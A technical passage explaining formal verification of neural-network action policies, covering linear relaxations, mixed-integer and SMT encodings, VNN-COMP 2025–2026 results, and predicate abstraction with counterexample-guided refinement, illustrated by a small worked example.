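With β = 1, x cancels and the bound is 0.3. In the "on" case, adding β(x − 4.5) has the same effect. The verifier optimises the β values together with the α values. Akinwande and colleagues point out that basic linear relaxation bounds each unit independently and cannot carry such conditions through the network.

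For a ReLU network, splitting on units always ends, because a linear program settles any case in which every unit is fixed as on or off. But in the worst case, the verifier has to check every on/off combination of the undecided units.

Verifiers usually look for a witness before attempting a proof. Li and colleagues describe the usual order in α,β-CROWN. The tool first runs projected gradient descent, which moves many trial inputs towards a violation and returns any that leave the box. If that fails, it computes bounds without splitting. It then starts branch and bound and continues to search for witnesses in the smaller pieces. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown", and the action stays on the region's list.

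In the running example, the search finds x = 4.5, where d is 0.3 and the network actually chooses "go". No split of the real interval can remove this point. But x is an integer, so 4.5 is not a state, and splitting into x ≤ 4 and x ≥ 5 excludes no states. The relaxation then gives an upper bound of −0.2 on d on both sides, so "back" is the only action the network can choose in the middle region.

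### Exact encodings

Instead of relaxing the network, a verifier can hand an exact description of it to a general-purpose solver. For a unit h = ReLU(z) with l ≤ z ≤ u and l < 0 < u, the standard mixed-integer encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 gives exactly the "on" case, because the second and fourth inequalities force h = z and the first then requires z ≥ 0. Setting δ = 0 gives exactly the "off" case, because the first and third force h = 0 and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The rest of the network is linear, so maximising d becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem that mature commercial solvers can handle. Units that are always on or always off need no δ. The middle region needs only one δ, and the solver returns a maximum of 0.3, or −0.2 if x must also be an integer.

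If δ may take any value from 0 to 1, the encoding's four inequalities reduce to the linear relaxation, which consists of h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the upper line through the end points. Solvers start from this relaxation, so tighter values of l and u shorten their search. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN uses this on smaller networks, where it bounds every unit with optimised relaxations and then gives the encoding to a mixed-integer solver.

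An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. It treats each unit as a choice between z ≥ 0 with h = z and z ≤ 0 with h = 0. It tries settings one at a time and backtracks when they contradict each other. The verifier NeuralSAT combines this kind of search with over-approximate bounds. When a combination of settings fails, NeuralSAT records the reason as a new constraint, so it can skip other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

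Exact encodings give a definite answer if they finish, but they scale poorly. Li and colleagues say this is because the solvers can make little use of GPUs and parallel computation. The mixed-integer encoding also requires piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, so it does not work for smooth functions such as tanh and sigmoid.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends more on the number of inputs and the type of activation than on the number of weights. The limits in this table are rules of thumb.

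| network | method to use |
|---|---|
| any network, as a first pass over many regions | intervals, then a linear relaxation where they fail |
| ReLU, up to a few hundred units | linear relaxation, then a mixed-integer or SMT encoding for undecided regions |
| up to about six inputs, any supported activation | linear relaxation with splits on the inputs |
| ReLU, many inputs | linear relaxation with optimised α and β, and splits on the units |
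| tanh, sigmoid, sine or products of variables | linear relaxation with lines fitted to each function, and splits that narrow their ranges |

PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, follows much the same pattern. It splits on inputs for small networks and on ReLU units for larger ones.

Smooth activations need different bounding lines. Where the function curves downwards, as sine does between 0 and π, the line joining the end points lies below it and any tangent lies above it. The reverse holds where it curves upwards. If the interval contains both kinds of curve, the verifier needs tangents on both sides. For a product xy with x between l₁ and u₁ and y between l₂ and u₂, one valid lower bound is l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂, which follows from (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0. α,β-CROWN has rules of this kind for operations including division, exponentials, square roots and softmax, so it can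 also bound the network and the system's dynamics together. Each split of a smooth unit tightens its bounds, but no finite number of splits makes the unit exactly linear on every piece.

### What current tools can solve

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares these tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues concluded in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the best tools were converging on linear bounds computed on GPUs, combined with branch and bound. The same approach won again in 2026.

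| tool | solved in 2025 | solved in 2026, out of 3,373 | method |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 3,164 | linear relaxation, branch and bound |
| Vibecheck | not entered | 3,108 | several kinds of bound, branch and bound |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 2,679 | zonotopes, branch and bound |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 2,637 | SMT-style search with bounds |
| SuperSimple | not entered | 1,551 | search for witnesses, linear relaxation, no splitting |

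The figures are for the regular track, which had 16 sets of problems in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the rise between them does not measure progress. Vibecheck came second with code its developers produced in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers counted no incorrect answers against it, one against α,β-CROWN and 94 against NeuralSAT. This count includes missing counterexamples, and rounding can also make a counterexample near the boundary fail when another program evaluates it.

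SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, helps show how much splitting contributes. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of some image benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 in the next table, had removed the cases that a plain linear relaxation could prove.

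| benchmark | parameters | inputs | solved by α,β-CROWN | proofs by α,β-CROWN | proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve, control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 54 |
| CORA, image classification | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 | 25 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 127 | 0 |

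The 45 ACAS Xu networks are policies in the sense used here. Each has 300 ReLU units, takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, and outputs one of five turning instructions. When researchers first tested properties of these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. With only five inputs, splitting the input region can make up for loose bounds. Agate, an unfinished tool that combines plain intervals with input splitting, proved 85 of the properties, more than SuperSimple, which uses tighter bounds but no splitting.

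A large network can still be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 instances on image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. It solved 38 of 60 instances on a set of image classifiers with thousands of inputs. The organisers deliberately made the classifier set difficult by choosing many instances on which α,β-CROWN had previously needed more than 100 seconds or had run out of time.

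Results for image classifiers do not carry over directly to policies. Tests on classifiers usually let each pixel vary only slightly around one picture, so most units keep one setting. A region of a policy's state space can be much wider, which leaves more units undecided. Among the benchmarks in the table, cersyve comes closest to checking a policy, because its properties must hold across a whole bounded state space and its networks include the system's dynamics. Those networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

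## Testing whether one step can cross from one region to another

Besides finding which actions a network can choose in a region, the verifier must check that one of them is available at a state where the network picks it and leads from that same state into the target region. Vinzent and colleagues' 2022 method, policy predicate abstraction, puts all these conditions into a single query for an SMT solver. Because this query is slow to solve, the method first tries faster ones, any of which can rule out the crossing.

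### The exact test

In the query, x is the state before the step and x′ is the state after it. For a source region A, a target region B and an operator with action a, the solver looks for values that satisfy every row of this table. The last column gives the constraints for "go" from middle to high in the running example.

| constraint | meaning | "go" from middle to high |
|---|---|---|
| range | every variable stays in its interval before and after the step | 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 10 |
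| source | every predicate has the truth value at x that defines A | x ≥ 3 is true, x ≥ 7 is false |
| guard | the operator's guard holds at x | x ≤ 7 |
| update | x′ follows from x by the operator's formula | x′ = x + 3 |
| target | every predicate has the truth value at x′ that defines B | x′ ≥ 3 and x′ ≥ 7 are true |
| network | every unit's output follows from its inputs | h₁ = ReLU(2−x), h₂ = ReLU(x−3), h₃ = ReLU(x−4.5) |
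| choice | a scores higher than every other action | 2h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − 1.2 > 0 |

Any solution is a witness, and if there is no solution, this operator cannot make the crossing. An action may have several operators, so the verifier tests each one and adds an edge if any test finds a solution. In the example, the first five rows reduce to 4 ≤ x ≤ 6 and the last two require d(x) > 0, but no integer satisfies both.

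Predicates can also compare variables. In an example from Vinzent and colleagues, x and y range from 0 to 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and an operator with the guard x ≥ y subtracts 1 from x. To check whether the operator can make the predicate false, the solver looks for values with x ≥ y and x − 1 < y. One solution is x = y = 1, so the edge exists.

The choice constraint uses ">", so when two actions tie for the top score, neither satisfies it, although a real policy would still pick one of them. The test stays sound if the constraint uses "≥" for every action that could win a tie. In the running example, "back" wins ties, so its constraint is d(x) ≤ 0.

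### Cheaper tests that can rule a crossing out

Most of the computation comes from the network's ReLU units. The verifier can make the query easier by dropping some of the constraints. Any state that satisfies all the constraints also satisfies the ones that remain, so if the smaller query has no solution, the full one has none either, and the verifier can stop. A solution to the smaller query may violate a dropped constraint, so it doesn't show that the full query has a solution.

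Vinzent and colleagues use four such tests. All of them keep the range and source constraints.

| test | other constraints kept | what a "no" rules out |
|---|---|---|
| availability: can the operator be applied anywhere in A? | guard | this operator, for every target |
| transition: can it lead from A to B if the policy is ignored? | guard, update, target | this operator, for target B |
| selection: does the policy pick the action anywhere in A? | network, choice | every operator of this action, for every target |
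| joint: does the policy pick the action where the operator can be applied? | guard, network, choice | this operator, for every target |

In the running example, "go" can lead into the high region only from 4 or above, so the transition test rules out a crossing from low to high without analyzing the network. For a step from high to high, "go" passes the availability and transition tests because it leads from 7 to 10. The selection test rules it out because the policy picks "back" throughout the high region.

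The joint test matters when the policy picks an action only where it is unavailable. Suppose {0, …, 6} is one region and the guard of "go" is 2 ≤ x ≤ 7. Within the region, the policy picks "go" only at 0 and 1, and "go" is available only from 2 to 6, so the availability and selection tests both pass. The joint test fails because no state is in both sets.

Passing all four tests does not prove a crossing. With the original guard, "go" from {0, …, 6} into the high region passes them all, and only the exact test rules out that crossing.

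The algorithm runs the tests in an order that lets an early "no" save as much work as possible. For each source region it does the following:

1. For each action, run the selection test. If it fails, skip all the action's operators.
2. For each remaining operator, run the availability test and then the joint test. If either fails, skip the operator.
3. List the target regions the operator might lead to.
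4. For each target, run the transition test, then the exact test. If both succeed, add the edge.

With 20 predicates there could be over a million target regions, so the third step does not try them all. The algorithm first checks, for each predicate separately, whether the source region and the operator determine its value after the step. From the middle region, "back" leads to a state between 2 and 5. This makes x′ ≥ 7 false and leaves x′ ≥ 3 open, so the only candidates are low and middle. The algorithm then tries both values for each open predicate, using relations between predicates to skip impossible combinations. For example, if x′ ≥ 7 is true, x′ ≥ 3 must also be true.

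Every test except the exact one is optional. The availability and transition tests do not involve the network and, according to Vinzent and colleagues, never hurt performance. The selection and joint tests query the network, which can take more time than it saves. In the experiments, these two tests tended to help when the regions were small and to slow the method down when the regions were large, because a large region makes each network query harder and the policy is more likely to pick any given action somewhere inside it. Vinzent and colleagues therefore switched both tests off in their main runs.

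### Replacing integers with real numbers

The state variables are integers, but the fastest solvers for neural networks work with real numbers. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes tools that check single decisions as the most mature class of policy verification tools. One is Marabou, an SMT solver for ReLU networks. It decides whether there is a real-valued input that, together with the network's output for it, satisfies given linear constraints.

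To use Marabou, the verifier lets every state variable take any real value in its range. This is called a continuous relaxation. Like the four tests above, it is sound because every integer solution is also a real solution. If Marabou finds no real solution, the crossing is impossible.

If Marabou finds a solution, the values may not be whole numbers. In the running example, the relaxed test for "go" from middle to high might return x = 4.5, which is not a state of the system. This result neither proves nor rules out the crossing.

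A general-purpose SMT solver can determine whether the crossing is possible by solving the exact integer query. Vinzent and colleagues used Z3. The relaxed test can make this query easier even when it fails to rule out the crossing, because Marabou computes bounds on each unit's input during the test. The verifier can then fix every unit that the bounds show is always on or always off. Fixing these units remains valid for the integer query because the integer states are among the real points that the bounds cover. In the running example, Z3 then has to split only the third unit into cases.

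The other way avoids Z3 for queries that involve the network. The verifier picks a variable v with a fractional value α and runs Marabou twice more, once with v ≤ ⌊α⌋ and once with v ≥ ⌈α⌉. Like the earlier split at 4.5, this loses no states. It splits again whenever a solution contains a fraction, drops a branch when Marabou finds no solution there, and stops with a witness as soon as Marabou returns whole numbers. The splitting must end because every variable has a bounded range.

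| query | values of x | largest d | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| relaxed test | 4 ≤ x ≤ 6 | 0.3, at x = 4.5 | undecided |
| branch x ≤ 4 | x = 4 | −0.2 | impossible |
| branch x ≥ 5 | 5 ≤ x ≤ 6 | −0.2, at x = 5 | impossible |

Both branches fail, so the policy cannot cross from middle to high. The same procedure also finds witnesses, such as one for "go" from low to middle. Marabou might first return x = 0.7, where d is 1.4. The branch x ≤ 0 then leaves only x = 0, where d is 2.8, which gives the witness 0→3.

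A verifier can also skip the exact test and keep an edge whenever the relaxed test finds a solution. This is still sound, but the graph may contain more false edges. In the running example, it would contain a false edge from middle to high, which would combine with the real edge from low to middle to form a path from low to the unsafe region. The safety proof would then fail. Splitting the middle region with the predicate x ≥ 5 would remove the false edge, because the relaxed test gives the right answer on {3, 4} and on {5, 6} without further splits. The next section explains how a verifier can find such predicates automatically.

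All the queries for a policy contain the same network, so a verifier can save time by reusing its analysis of that network. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes an earlier test for transitions between regions that analyses the network once in advance. For a network with one hidden layer and 452 neurons, this analysis took 31 minutes and found only 816 feasible on/off combinations of the ReLU units. It also produced counterexamples that made the later transition tests 100 to 1,000 times faster.

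*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* applies a similar idea to Marabou. The solver records combinations of on/off settings it has found impossible. These remain impossible in any query that only adds constraints, so the solver can skip them there. Branching on fractional values produces such queries.

### How well the method worked

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on four planning problems.

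| problem | unsafe state | starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | the car has hit a wall | 1,000, chosen at random |
| Blocksworld, with 6 or 8 blocks | all the blocks are on the table | 202 or 4,139 |
| 8-puzzle, with sliding tiles | a particular tile is in a forbidden position | 4,900 |
| Transport, with 10 locations and 15 packages | the truck crosses a bridge carrying more than one package | over 11.7 million |

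In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, a move may fail, which raises the cost of moving that block or tile. Only some policies took these costs as inputs. For each problem, Vinzent and colleagues used deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to train networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. Each verification run could use up to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

They compared five versions of the one-step test. The first four give exact answers.

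| version | relaxed test | exact test | result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | Z3 | finished in only a few cases |
| Mar+Z3 | Marabou | Z3 | much better than Base, but still slow |
| Mar+Z3(Mar) | Marabou | Z3, with known units fixed | sometimes substantially faster than Mar+Z3 |
| BnB(Mar) | Marabou | Marabou, branching on fractions | fastest exact version |
| Mar | Marabou | none | slightly faster than BnB(Mar) |

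Dropping Z3 for queries that contain the network gave the largest improvement. After that change, branching on fractional values to get exact answers took only slightly longer than accepting every relaxed solution. Mazouni and colleagues point out that most of these optimisations work only for ReLU networks.

The number of predicates also had a large effect on the running time. Vinzent and colleagues chose the predicates by hand, all of the form v ≥ c, and added them gradually until every state had its own region. The method was usually fastest with an intermediate number of predicates. Adding predicates makes the regions smaller and the network queries easier, but the number of regions grows exponentially. In the two Blocksworld problems, the method was fastest with 40% and 56% of the full set, where the predicates captured everything except the move costs.

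At that point the method proved the Blocksworld policies safe from every start region. In the 8-puzzle, it proved 4,839 of the 4,900 start regions safe. It could count these separately because it keeps building the graph after reaching an unsafe region, which other start regions may have no path to. The remaining 61 may also be safe, but the method did not prove it. The exception was Racetrack, where the method needed a separate region for every state before it could prove anything.

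The bounded checker, which looks for unsafe paths of limited length, had the opposite strengths. The table gives results for networks with 16, 32 and 64 units per layer, in that order.

| problem | shortest unsafe path, in steps | time to find it, in seconds | longest path length checked in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 3, 3, 3 | 37, 40, 317 | 12, 11, 7 |
| 6 blocks, with costs | none found | – | 6, 5, 4 |
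| 8 blocks, ignoring costs | none found | – | 5, 5, 4 |
| 8-puzzle, ignoring costs | 2, none, none | 73, –, – | 7, 3, 0 |
| 8-puzzle, with costs | none found | – | 3, 3, 0 |
| Transport | 1, 1, none | 57, 20,548, – | 2, 1, 0 |

A zero in the last column means that the checker did not finish checking even one-step paths within twelve hours. This happened with the largest network in both Transport and the 8-puzzle. Path length cannot explain this, because a one-step query contains only one copy of the network. The start region also matters, because the query covers every starting position at once, while policy predicate abstraction divides them among many smaller regions.

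The bounded checker was simple, so a better one might get further. Vinzent and colleagues (2023) compared an automated version of their method with nuXmv, an established model checker. nuXmv sometimes found unsafe paths faster, but only their method proved any policy safe.

### Choosing only among available actions

The policies in these experiments can pick an unavailable action, which stops the run. Many practical policies avoid this through applicability filtering, which means they ignore unavailable actions and pick the highest-scoring one that remains. Filtering makes training easier, because the network doesn't have to learn which actions are available. It also means a policy can no longer count as safe just because it gets stuck.

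To see the difference, suppose "back" in the running example is available only when x ≥ 5. Without filtering, a run from 0 goes to 3, where the policy picks "back" and gets stuck. Runs from 1 and 2 also get stuck before they reach the high region, so the policy is safe from low. With filtering, the policy must pick "go" at 3 because it is the only available action. The run from 0 then continues 3→6→5→4→7 and reaches the unsafe region.

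Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, added filtering to policy predicate abstraction. Only the choice constraint changes. Without filtering, action a must score higher than every other action b. With filtering, it is enough that, for each b,

score(a) > score(b), or b is unavailable.

In the modified example, the test for "go" from middle to high checks whether any integer x from 4 to 6 satisfies d(x) > 0 or x ≤ 4. The value x = 4 does, and "go" leads from there to 7.

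The second half of this condition can become very large. An action is unavailable only if the guards of all its operators fail, and a guard fails if any one of its constraints fails. Suppose b has k operators, each with m constraints in its guard. Marabou accepts an "or" condition only as a list of alternatives, each made of linear constraints that must all hold. Writing "b is unavailable" in this form requires a separate alternative for each way of picking one failing constraint from every guard, which gives mᵏ alternatives. In the 8-puzzle, "left" has a separate operator for each of the eight tiles, so three constraints per guard would give 3⁸ = 6,561 alternatives.

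Vinzent and Hoffmann avoid this by writing one smaller condition for each operator of b:

score(a) > score(b), or constraint 1 fails, or …, or constraint m fails.

Requiring all k conditions to hold is equivalent to the original. If a scores higher than b, every condition is satisfied; otherwise, each guard has to fail. The eight operators now need eight conditions with four alternatives each.

Three further changes shrink the query:

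- If the availability test has already shown that an operator of b cannot be applied anywhere in the region, its condition always holds, and the verifier drops it.
- The verifier uses the range of each variable to find constraints that are always true or always false in the region. In the original example, "back" is unavailable only when x < 1, which is impossible in the middle region, so the condition for "go" reduces to d(x) > 0.
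- Marabou introduces an extra variable for each linear expression in an "or" condition. If the same expression appears several times, perhaps with different constants, as in x + y ≥ 3 and x + y ≥ 5, one extra variable can serve for all of them.

Vinzent and Hoffmann also made runs stop at the goal, so an unsafe state counts only if the policy reaches it before the goal. They did this by adding "the goal is not yet reached" to every guard and to the unsafe condition. This increased the running time only slightly and did not change which policies were safe.

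The next table gives some of their running times in seconds, with the same limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. The last column is for the method without filtering and without stopping at the goal.

| problem and units per layer | filtering, no simplifications | filtering, all four simplifications | no filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs, 16 | 8,550 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs, 64 | 29,202 | 214 | 14 |
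| 4 blocks, with costs, 16 | 41,459 | 40 | 27 |
| 6 blocks, ignoring costs, 16 | over the limit | 22,756 | 98 |
| 6 blocks, ignoring costs, 64 | over the limit | over the limit | 613 |
| 8-puzzle, ignoring costs, 32 | over the limit | 12,263 | 15,789 |
| Transport, 16 | 24 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Of the 27 combinations of problem and network, the version with no simplifications finished 7, the version with all four finished 18, and the method without filtering finished 19. Writing a separate condition for each operator helped most, raising the count from 7 to 17 on its own, and sharing extra variables helped least.

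Vinzent and Hoffmann describe the final running times as close to those without filtering. This is true for some problems, but the smallest six-block policy in the table took more than 200 times as long with filtering. The totals of 18 and 19 finished cases are also close, but with filtering the method finished four fewer Blocksworld cases and three more in the 8-puzzle.

One reason for the 8-puzzle results may be that filtering made some policies unsafe, and finding a violation can be quicker than proving that none exists. The policy with 32 units per layer that ignores costs was safe without filtering but unsafe with it, so it had been safe only because it got stuck. Vinzent and Hoffmann suspect that the same happened in the other 8-puzzle cases that only the filtered version finished. All these policies were trained without filtering, so the results do not show how safe a policy trained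 with filtering would be.

Filtering still takes a lot of time and memory in more recent work. When Vinzent and colleagues extended the method to probabilities in 2026, 9 of the 13 filtered cases they reported ran out of time or memory, compared with 7 of the 19 unfiltered ones. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* adapts both the one-step test and the filtering to policies made of decision trees, which need a different solver.

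## Building the graph of regions and refining it after a false alarm

The one-step test determines whether to include a single edge in the region graph. A verifier still has to choose which edges to test. If the included edges form a path to an unsafe region, but no real run follows that path, the verifier also has to find predicates that remove it.

### Searching forward from the start

Vinzent and colleagues (2022) build the graph by forward search. The verifier begins with a list of all the start regions. It takes a region off the list, runs the one-step tests on it, and adds each newly reached region to the list. The search ends when the list is empty. If none of the regions found contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

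In the running example, a search that starts in the low region reaches only low and middle, so it never tests steps out of high. If the verifier ignored the policy, the search would have to cover all three regions.

Vinzent and colleagues build only the regions that a fixed policy can reach from a fixed start. These are often a small part of the whole graph, and they found that skipping the rest was crucial in practice. The drawback is that a new start condition requires a new search, whereas the whole graph could be built once and used for every choice of start and unsafe states.

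The number of regions is often far below the limit of 2ⁿ for n predicates, because many combinations of predicates about the same variable are impossible. A variable with three thresholds has only four possible ranges, so ten such variables give 4¹⁰ regions, about a million, even though the limit for their 30 predicates is 2³⁰, about a billion. The number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

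To list a region's possible successors, the verifier decides one predicate at a time, as described for the one-step test. It computes the constraints between predicates only once, before the search begins.

### The refinement loop

To replace hand-picked predicates, Vinzent and colleagues in 2023 adapted counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, usually shortened to CEGAR, which Clarke and colleagues had introduced for systems without a policy. The loop works like this:

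1. Search the region graph for a path from a start region to an unsafe region. If there is none, report that the policy is safe.
2. Take the operators along the path and ask an SMT solver for a start state, in the path's first region, from which these operators lead to an unsafe state. Ignore the policy. If there is no such state, add predicates that capture what went wrong and return to step 1.
3. Run the policy on each state of the concrete path that the solver found. If it picks the required action every time, report that the policy is unsafe and return the path. Otherwise, add predicates based on the first state where it picks a different action, and return to step 1.

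A false alarm occurs either because the dynamics do not allow the path or because they allow it but the policy chooses other actions. Steps 2 and 3 distinguish these two causes, the second of which does not exist in ordinary predicate abstraction. Neither step requires a solver to analyze the network, because step 2 leaves it out and step 3 only evaluates it.

In the running example, suppose the start states are x ≤ 2 and the unsafe states are x ≥ 5. The middle region contains 3, 4, 5 and 6, so it counts as unsafe even though 3 and 4 are safe.

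| round | regions | path to an unsafe region | concrete path, ignoring the policy | predicate added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0, 1, 2}, {3, …, 6}, {7, …, 10} | "go" from {0, 1, 2} to {3, …, 6} | 2→5, but the policy picks "back" at 2 | x ≥ 2 |
| 2 | {0, 1}, {2}, {3, …, 6}, {7, …, 10} | "go" from {0, 1} to {3, …, 6} | none, because 0 and 1 lead only to 3 and 4 | x ≥ 5 |
| 3 | {0, 1}, {2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, …, 10} | none | – | – |

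In round 3, "go" leads from {0, 1} to {3, 4}, while "back" leads from {2} to {0, 1} and from {3, 4} to {2} or to another state in {3, 4}. The search reaches only these three regions, and none of them contains an unsafe state, so the policy is safe. Together the regions contain exactly the states the policy can reach, 0 to 4.

The starting predicates can change how much work the loop does. The 2023 tool starts with none, so all 11 states share one region that is both a start region and an unsafe one, and the first path has no steps. No state is both a start state (x ≤ 2) and an unsafe state (x ≥ 5), so the loop adds the predicate x ≥ 5. This splits the states into {0, …, 4} and {5, …, 10}. The policy cannot cross from the first region to the second, because "go" crosses only from 2, 3 and 4, and the policy picks "back" at all three. The proof therefore needs only one predicate, whereas the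 loop ended with four when it started from x ≥ 3 and x ≥ 7.

### When the dynamics do not allow the path

In round 2, no start state in {0, 1} satisfies x ≥ 5 after "go". To remove the false path, the regions must separate states by whether x ≥ 5 will hold after the step. The verifier finds the predicate for this by computing a weakest precondition, which is the exact condition a state must meet for a given condition to hold after an update. This takes only substitution. "Go" replaces x with x + 3, so x ≥ 5 holds afterwards exactly when x + 3 ≥ 5, which means x ≥ 2. The verifier adds both x ≥ 5 and x ≥ 2, although it already had x ≥ 2 from round 1.

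On a longer path, the verifier repeats the substitution for each operator, from the last to the first, and adds every resulting condition as a predicate. An earlier example had the regions {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4, 6} and {5}, and a false path that reached 5 by "go" and then "back". Before "back", the condition x = 5 becomes x − 1 = 5, which simplifies to x = 6. Before "go", that becomes x + 3 = 6, which simplifies to x = 3. The verifier already had the predicate x = 5, but that predicate did not separate 6, the only value from which "back" reaches 5, from 3 and 4. Adding x = 6 separates them and removes the path.

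Sometimes the path fails earlier because an operator's guard cannot hold at that operator's step. The solver therefore checks increasingly long prefixes of the path until one fails, and the verifier traces back the guard that failed.

The check in step 2 fixes the start region and the sequence of operators but ignores the regions in between. Vinzent and colleagues chose this because several paths in the graph can share a sequence, so one refinement may deal with all of them. Ignoring the intermediate regions can't cause a wrong "unsafe" verdict, because a concrete path that the policy follows to an unsafe state is a real run even if it passes through other regions.

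### When the policy chooses otherwise

In round 1, the dynamics allow the step from 2 to 5, but the policy picks "back" at 2. The graph has the edge because "go" crosses from other states in the region, such as 1. The ideal predicate would follow the policy's decision boundary, which separates the states where it picks "go" from those where it doesn't. Vinzent and colleagues left finding such predicates to future work and used two simpler methods, both based on individual states.

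Witness splitting compares s, the state where the policy disagreed, with w, the state that the one-step test returned as a witness for the edge. Let w(v) be the value of variable v in w. For each variable v that is larger in s than in w, witness splitting adds the predicate v > w(v). For each variable that is smaller in s, it adds v < w(v). In the example, s is 2 and w is 1, so the new predicate is x > 1, which for integers is the same as x ≥ 2. The result depends on which witness the solver returns. If the witness were 0, the predicate would be x > 0, which would leave 1 and 2 in the same region, and the verifier would have to separate them in a later round.

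Concretisation exclusion separates s from every other state, without using the witness. For each variable v, it adds two predicates, v ≤ s(v) − 1 and v ≥ s(v) + 1. For s = 2 these are x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 3, which give the same regions as witness splitting. The methods differ when there are more variables. Suppose s has x = 2 and y = 9, while w has x = 1 and y = 4. Witness splitting adds x > 1 and y > 4, while concretisation exclusion adds x ≤ 1, x ≥ 3, y ≤ 8 and y ≥ 10.

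If the policy first disagrees later in the path, the verifier traces the new conditions back to the start with weakest preconditions, as before.

Step 3 checks only one concrete path, so it can dismiss a path that another start state in the region really follows. An exact check would have to consider every start state in the region at once, in one long query over all the steps. Suppose the unsafe states were x ≥ 4. The solver could then return 2→5 as the concrete path, and the verifier would reject it because the policy picks "back" at 2. But the policy picks "go" at 1, which leads to 4. The mistake delays the answer but doesn't make it wrong. After the split at x ≥ 2, the region {0, 1} still has an edge to the middle region, the only concrete path is now 1→4, and the verifier reports the policy as unsafe.

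### Why the loop ends

Vinzent and colleagues proved that on a finite state space the loop always ends with either a proof of safety or a real unsafe run, whichever predicates it starts with. Their proof shows that every refinement separates at least two states that shared a region, so the number of non-empty regions rises each time, and it cannot exceed the number of states. The running example has 11 states and started with three regions, so it could need at most eight refinements, and it needed two.

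*Proof.* Let R₀, …, Rᵢ be the regions on a spurious path, up to the region where the verifier found the failure. Each edge from Rⱼ to Rⱼ₊₁ has a witness wⱼ in Rⱼ, and the step from wⱼ leads to a state in Rⱼ₊₁. The next edge's witness, wⱼ₊₁, may differ from the state that step reaches, so the path in the graph consists of real steps joined by jumps within regions. If the failure is at the end of the path, let wᵢ be an unsafe state in the last region.

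The verifier also has a concrete path s₀, …, sᵢ that uses the same operators and starts in R₀, though the policy may not follow it. Let φ be the condition that the verifier traces back. It always has different truth values at sᵢ and wᵢ:

- If the dynamics are the cause, φ is the guard or unsafe condition that failed. It holds at wᵢ but not at sᵢ.
- If the policy is the cause, φ is a condition chosen to separate sᵢ from wᵢ.

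Let φⱼ be the weakest precondition of φ at position j, so that φᵢ is φ itself. The refinement adds all of φ₀, …, φᵢ as predicates. If some jump joins two states that differ on one of them, those two states shared a region and are now apart. Otherwise the truth value stays the same along the whole path in the graph: across each step by the definition of a weakest precondition, and across each jump because the two states agree. So φ₀ has the same value at w₀ as φ has at wᵢ. On the concrete path, φ₀ has the same value at s₀ as φ has at sᵢ. These values differ, so the refinement has separated w₀ from s₀, which were both in R₀. ∎

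In round 2 of the example, the witness 1 leads to 4, but the path fails at the next step because it jumps from 4 to the unsafe state 5. States 4 and 5 were in the same region until the verifier added the condition x ≥ 5.

The guarantee is weak in practice because the number of states can be enormous, and the loop may have to run until a large share of them are each in a separate region. If variables are real-valued, the number of states is infinite and the argument no longer applies, although the graph for any given set of predicates is still finite.

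### Making each round faster

A round can stop as soon as the search reaches an unsafe region, so it helps to find one quickly. The 2023 tool scores each region by counting the predicates whose value there differs from the value they must have in every unsafe state. It always expands the region with the lowest score. Suppose the unsafe states are those with x ≥ 5, and the predicates are x ≥ 2, x ≥ 3, x ≥ 5 and x ≥ 7. The first three are true in every unsafe state, while x ≥ 7 can be true or false, so it doesn't count toward the score. The region {0, 1} therefore scores 3, {2} scores 2, {3, 4} scores 1 and {5, 6} scores 0.

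This ordering also speeds up proofs of safety, because only the last round of a proof has to explore everything the policy can reach, and every earlier round ends at a false alarm. For one unsafe eight-block policy, the ordering cut the running time from 28,757 seconds to 169. Without the ordering, the tool ran out of time on seven of the policies it had solved, six of them safe. The ordering made almost no difference in the Transport problem, where the unsafe runs are a single step long.

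The tool also reuses results from earlier rounds. If there was no edge between two regions, there is none between their pieces. If there was an edge, it remains between the pieces where its witness starts and ends. After the split at x ≥ 2, for example, the verifier does not need to check again for edges from {0, 1} or {2} to high, and the witness 1→4 still establishes an edge from {0, 1}. Reuse shortened the running time in 17 cases, usually by a small amount.

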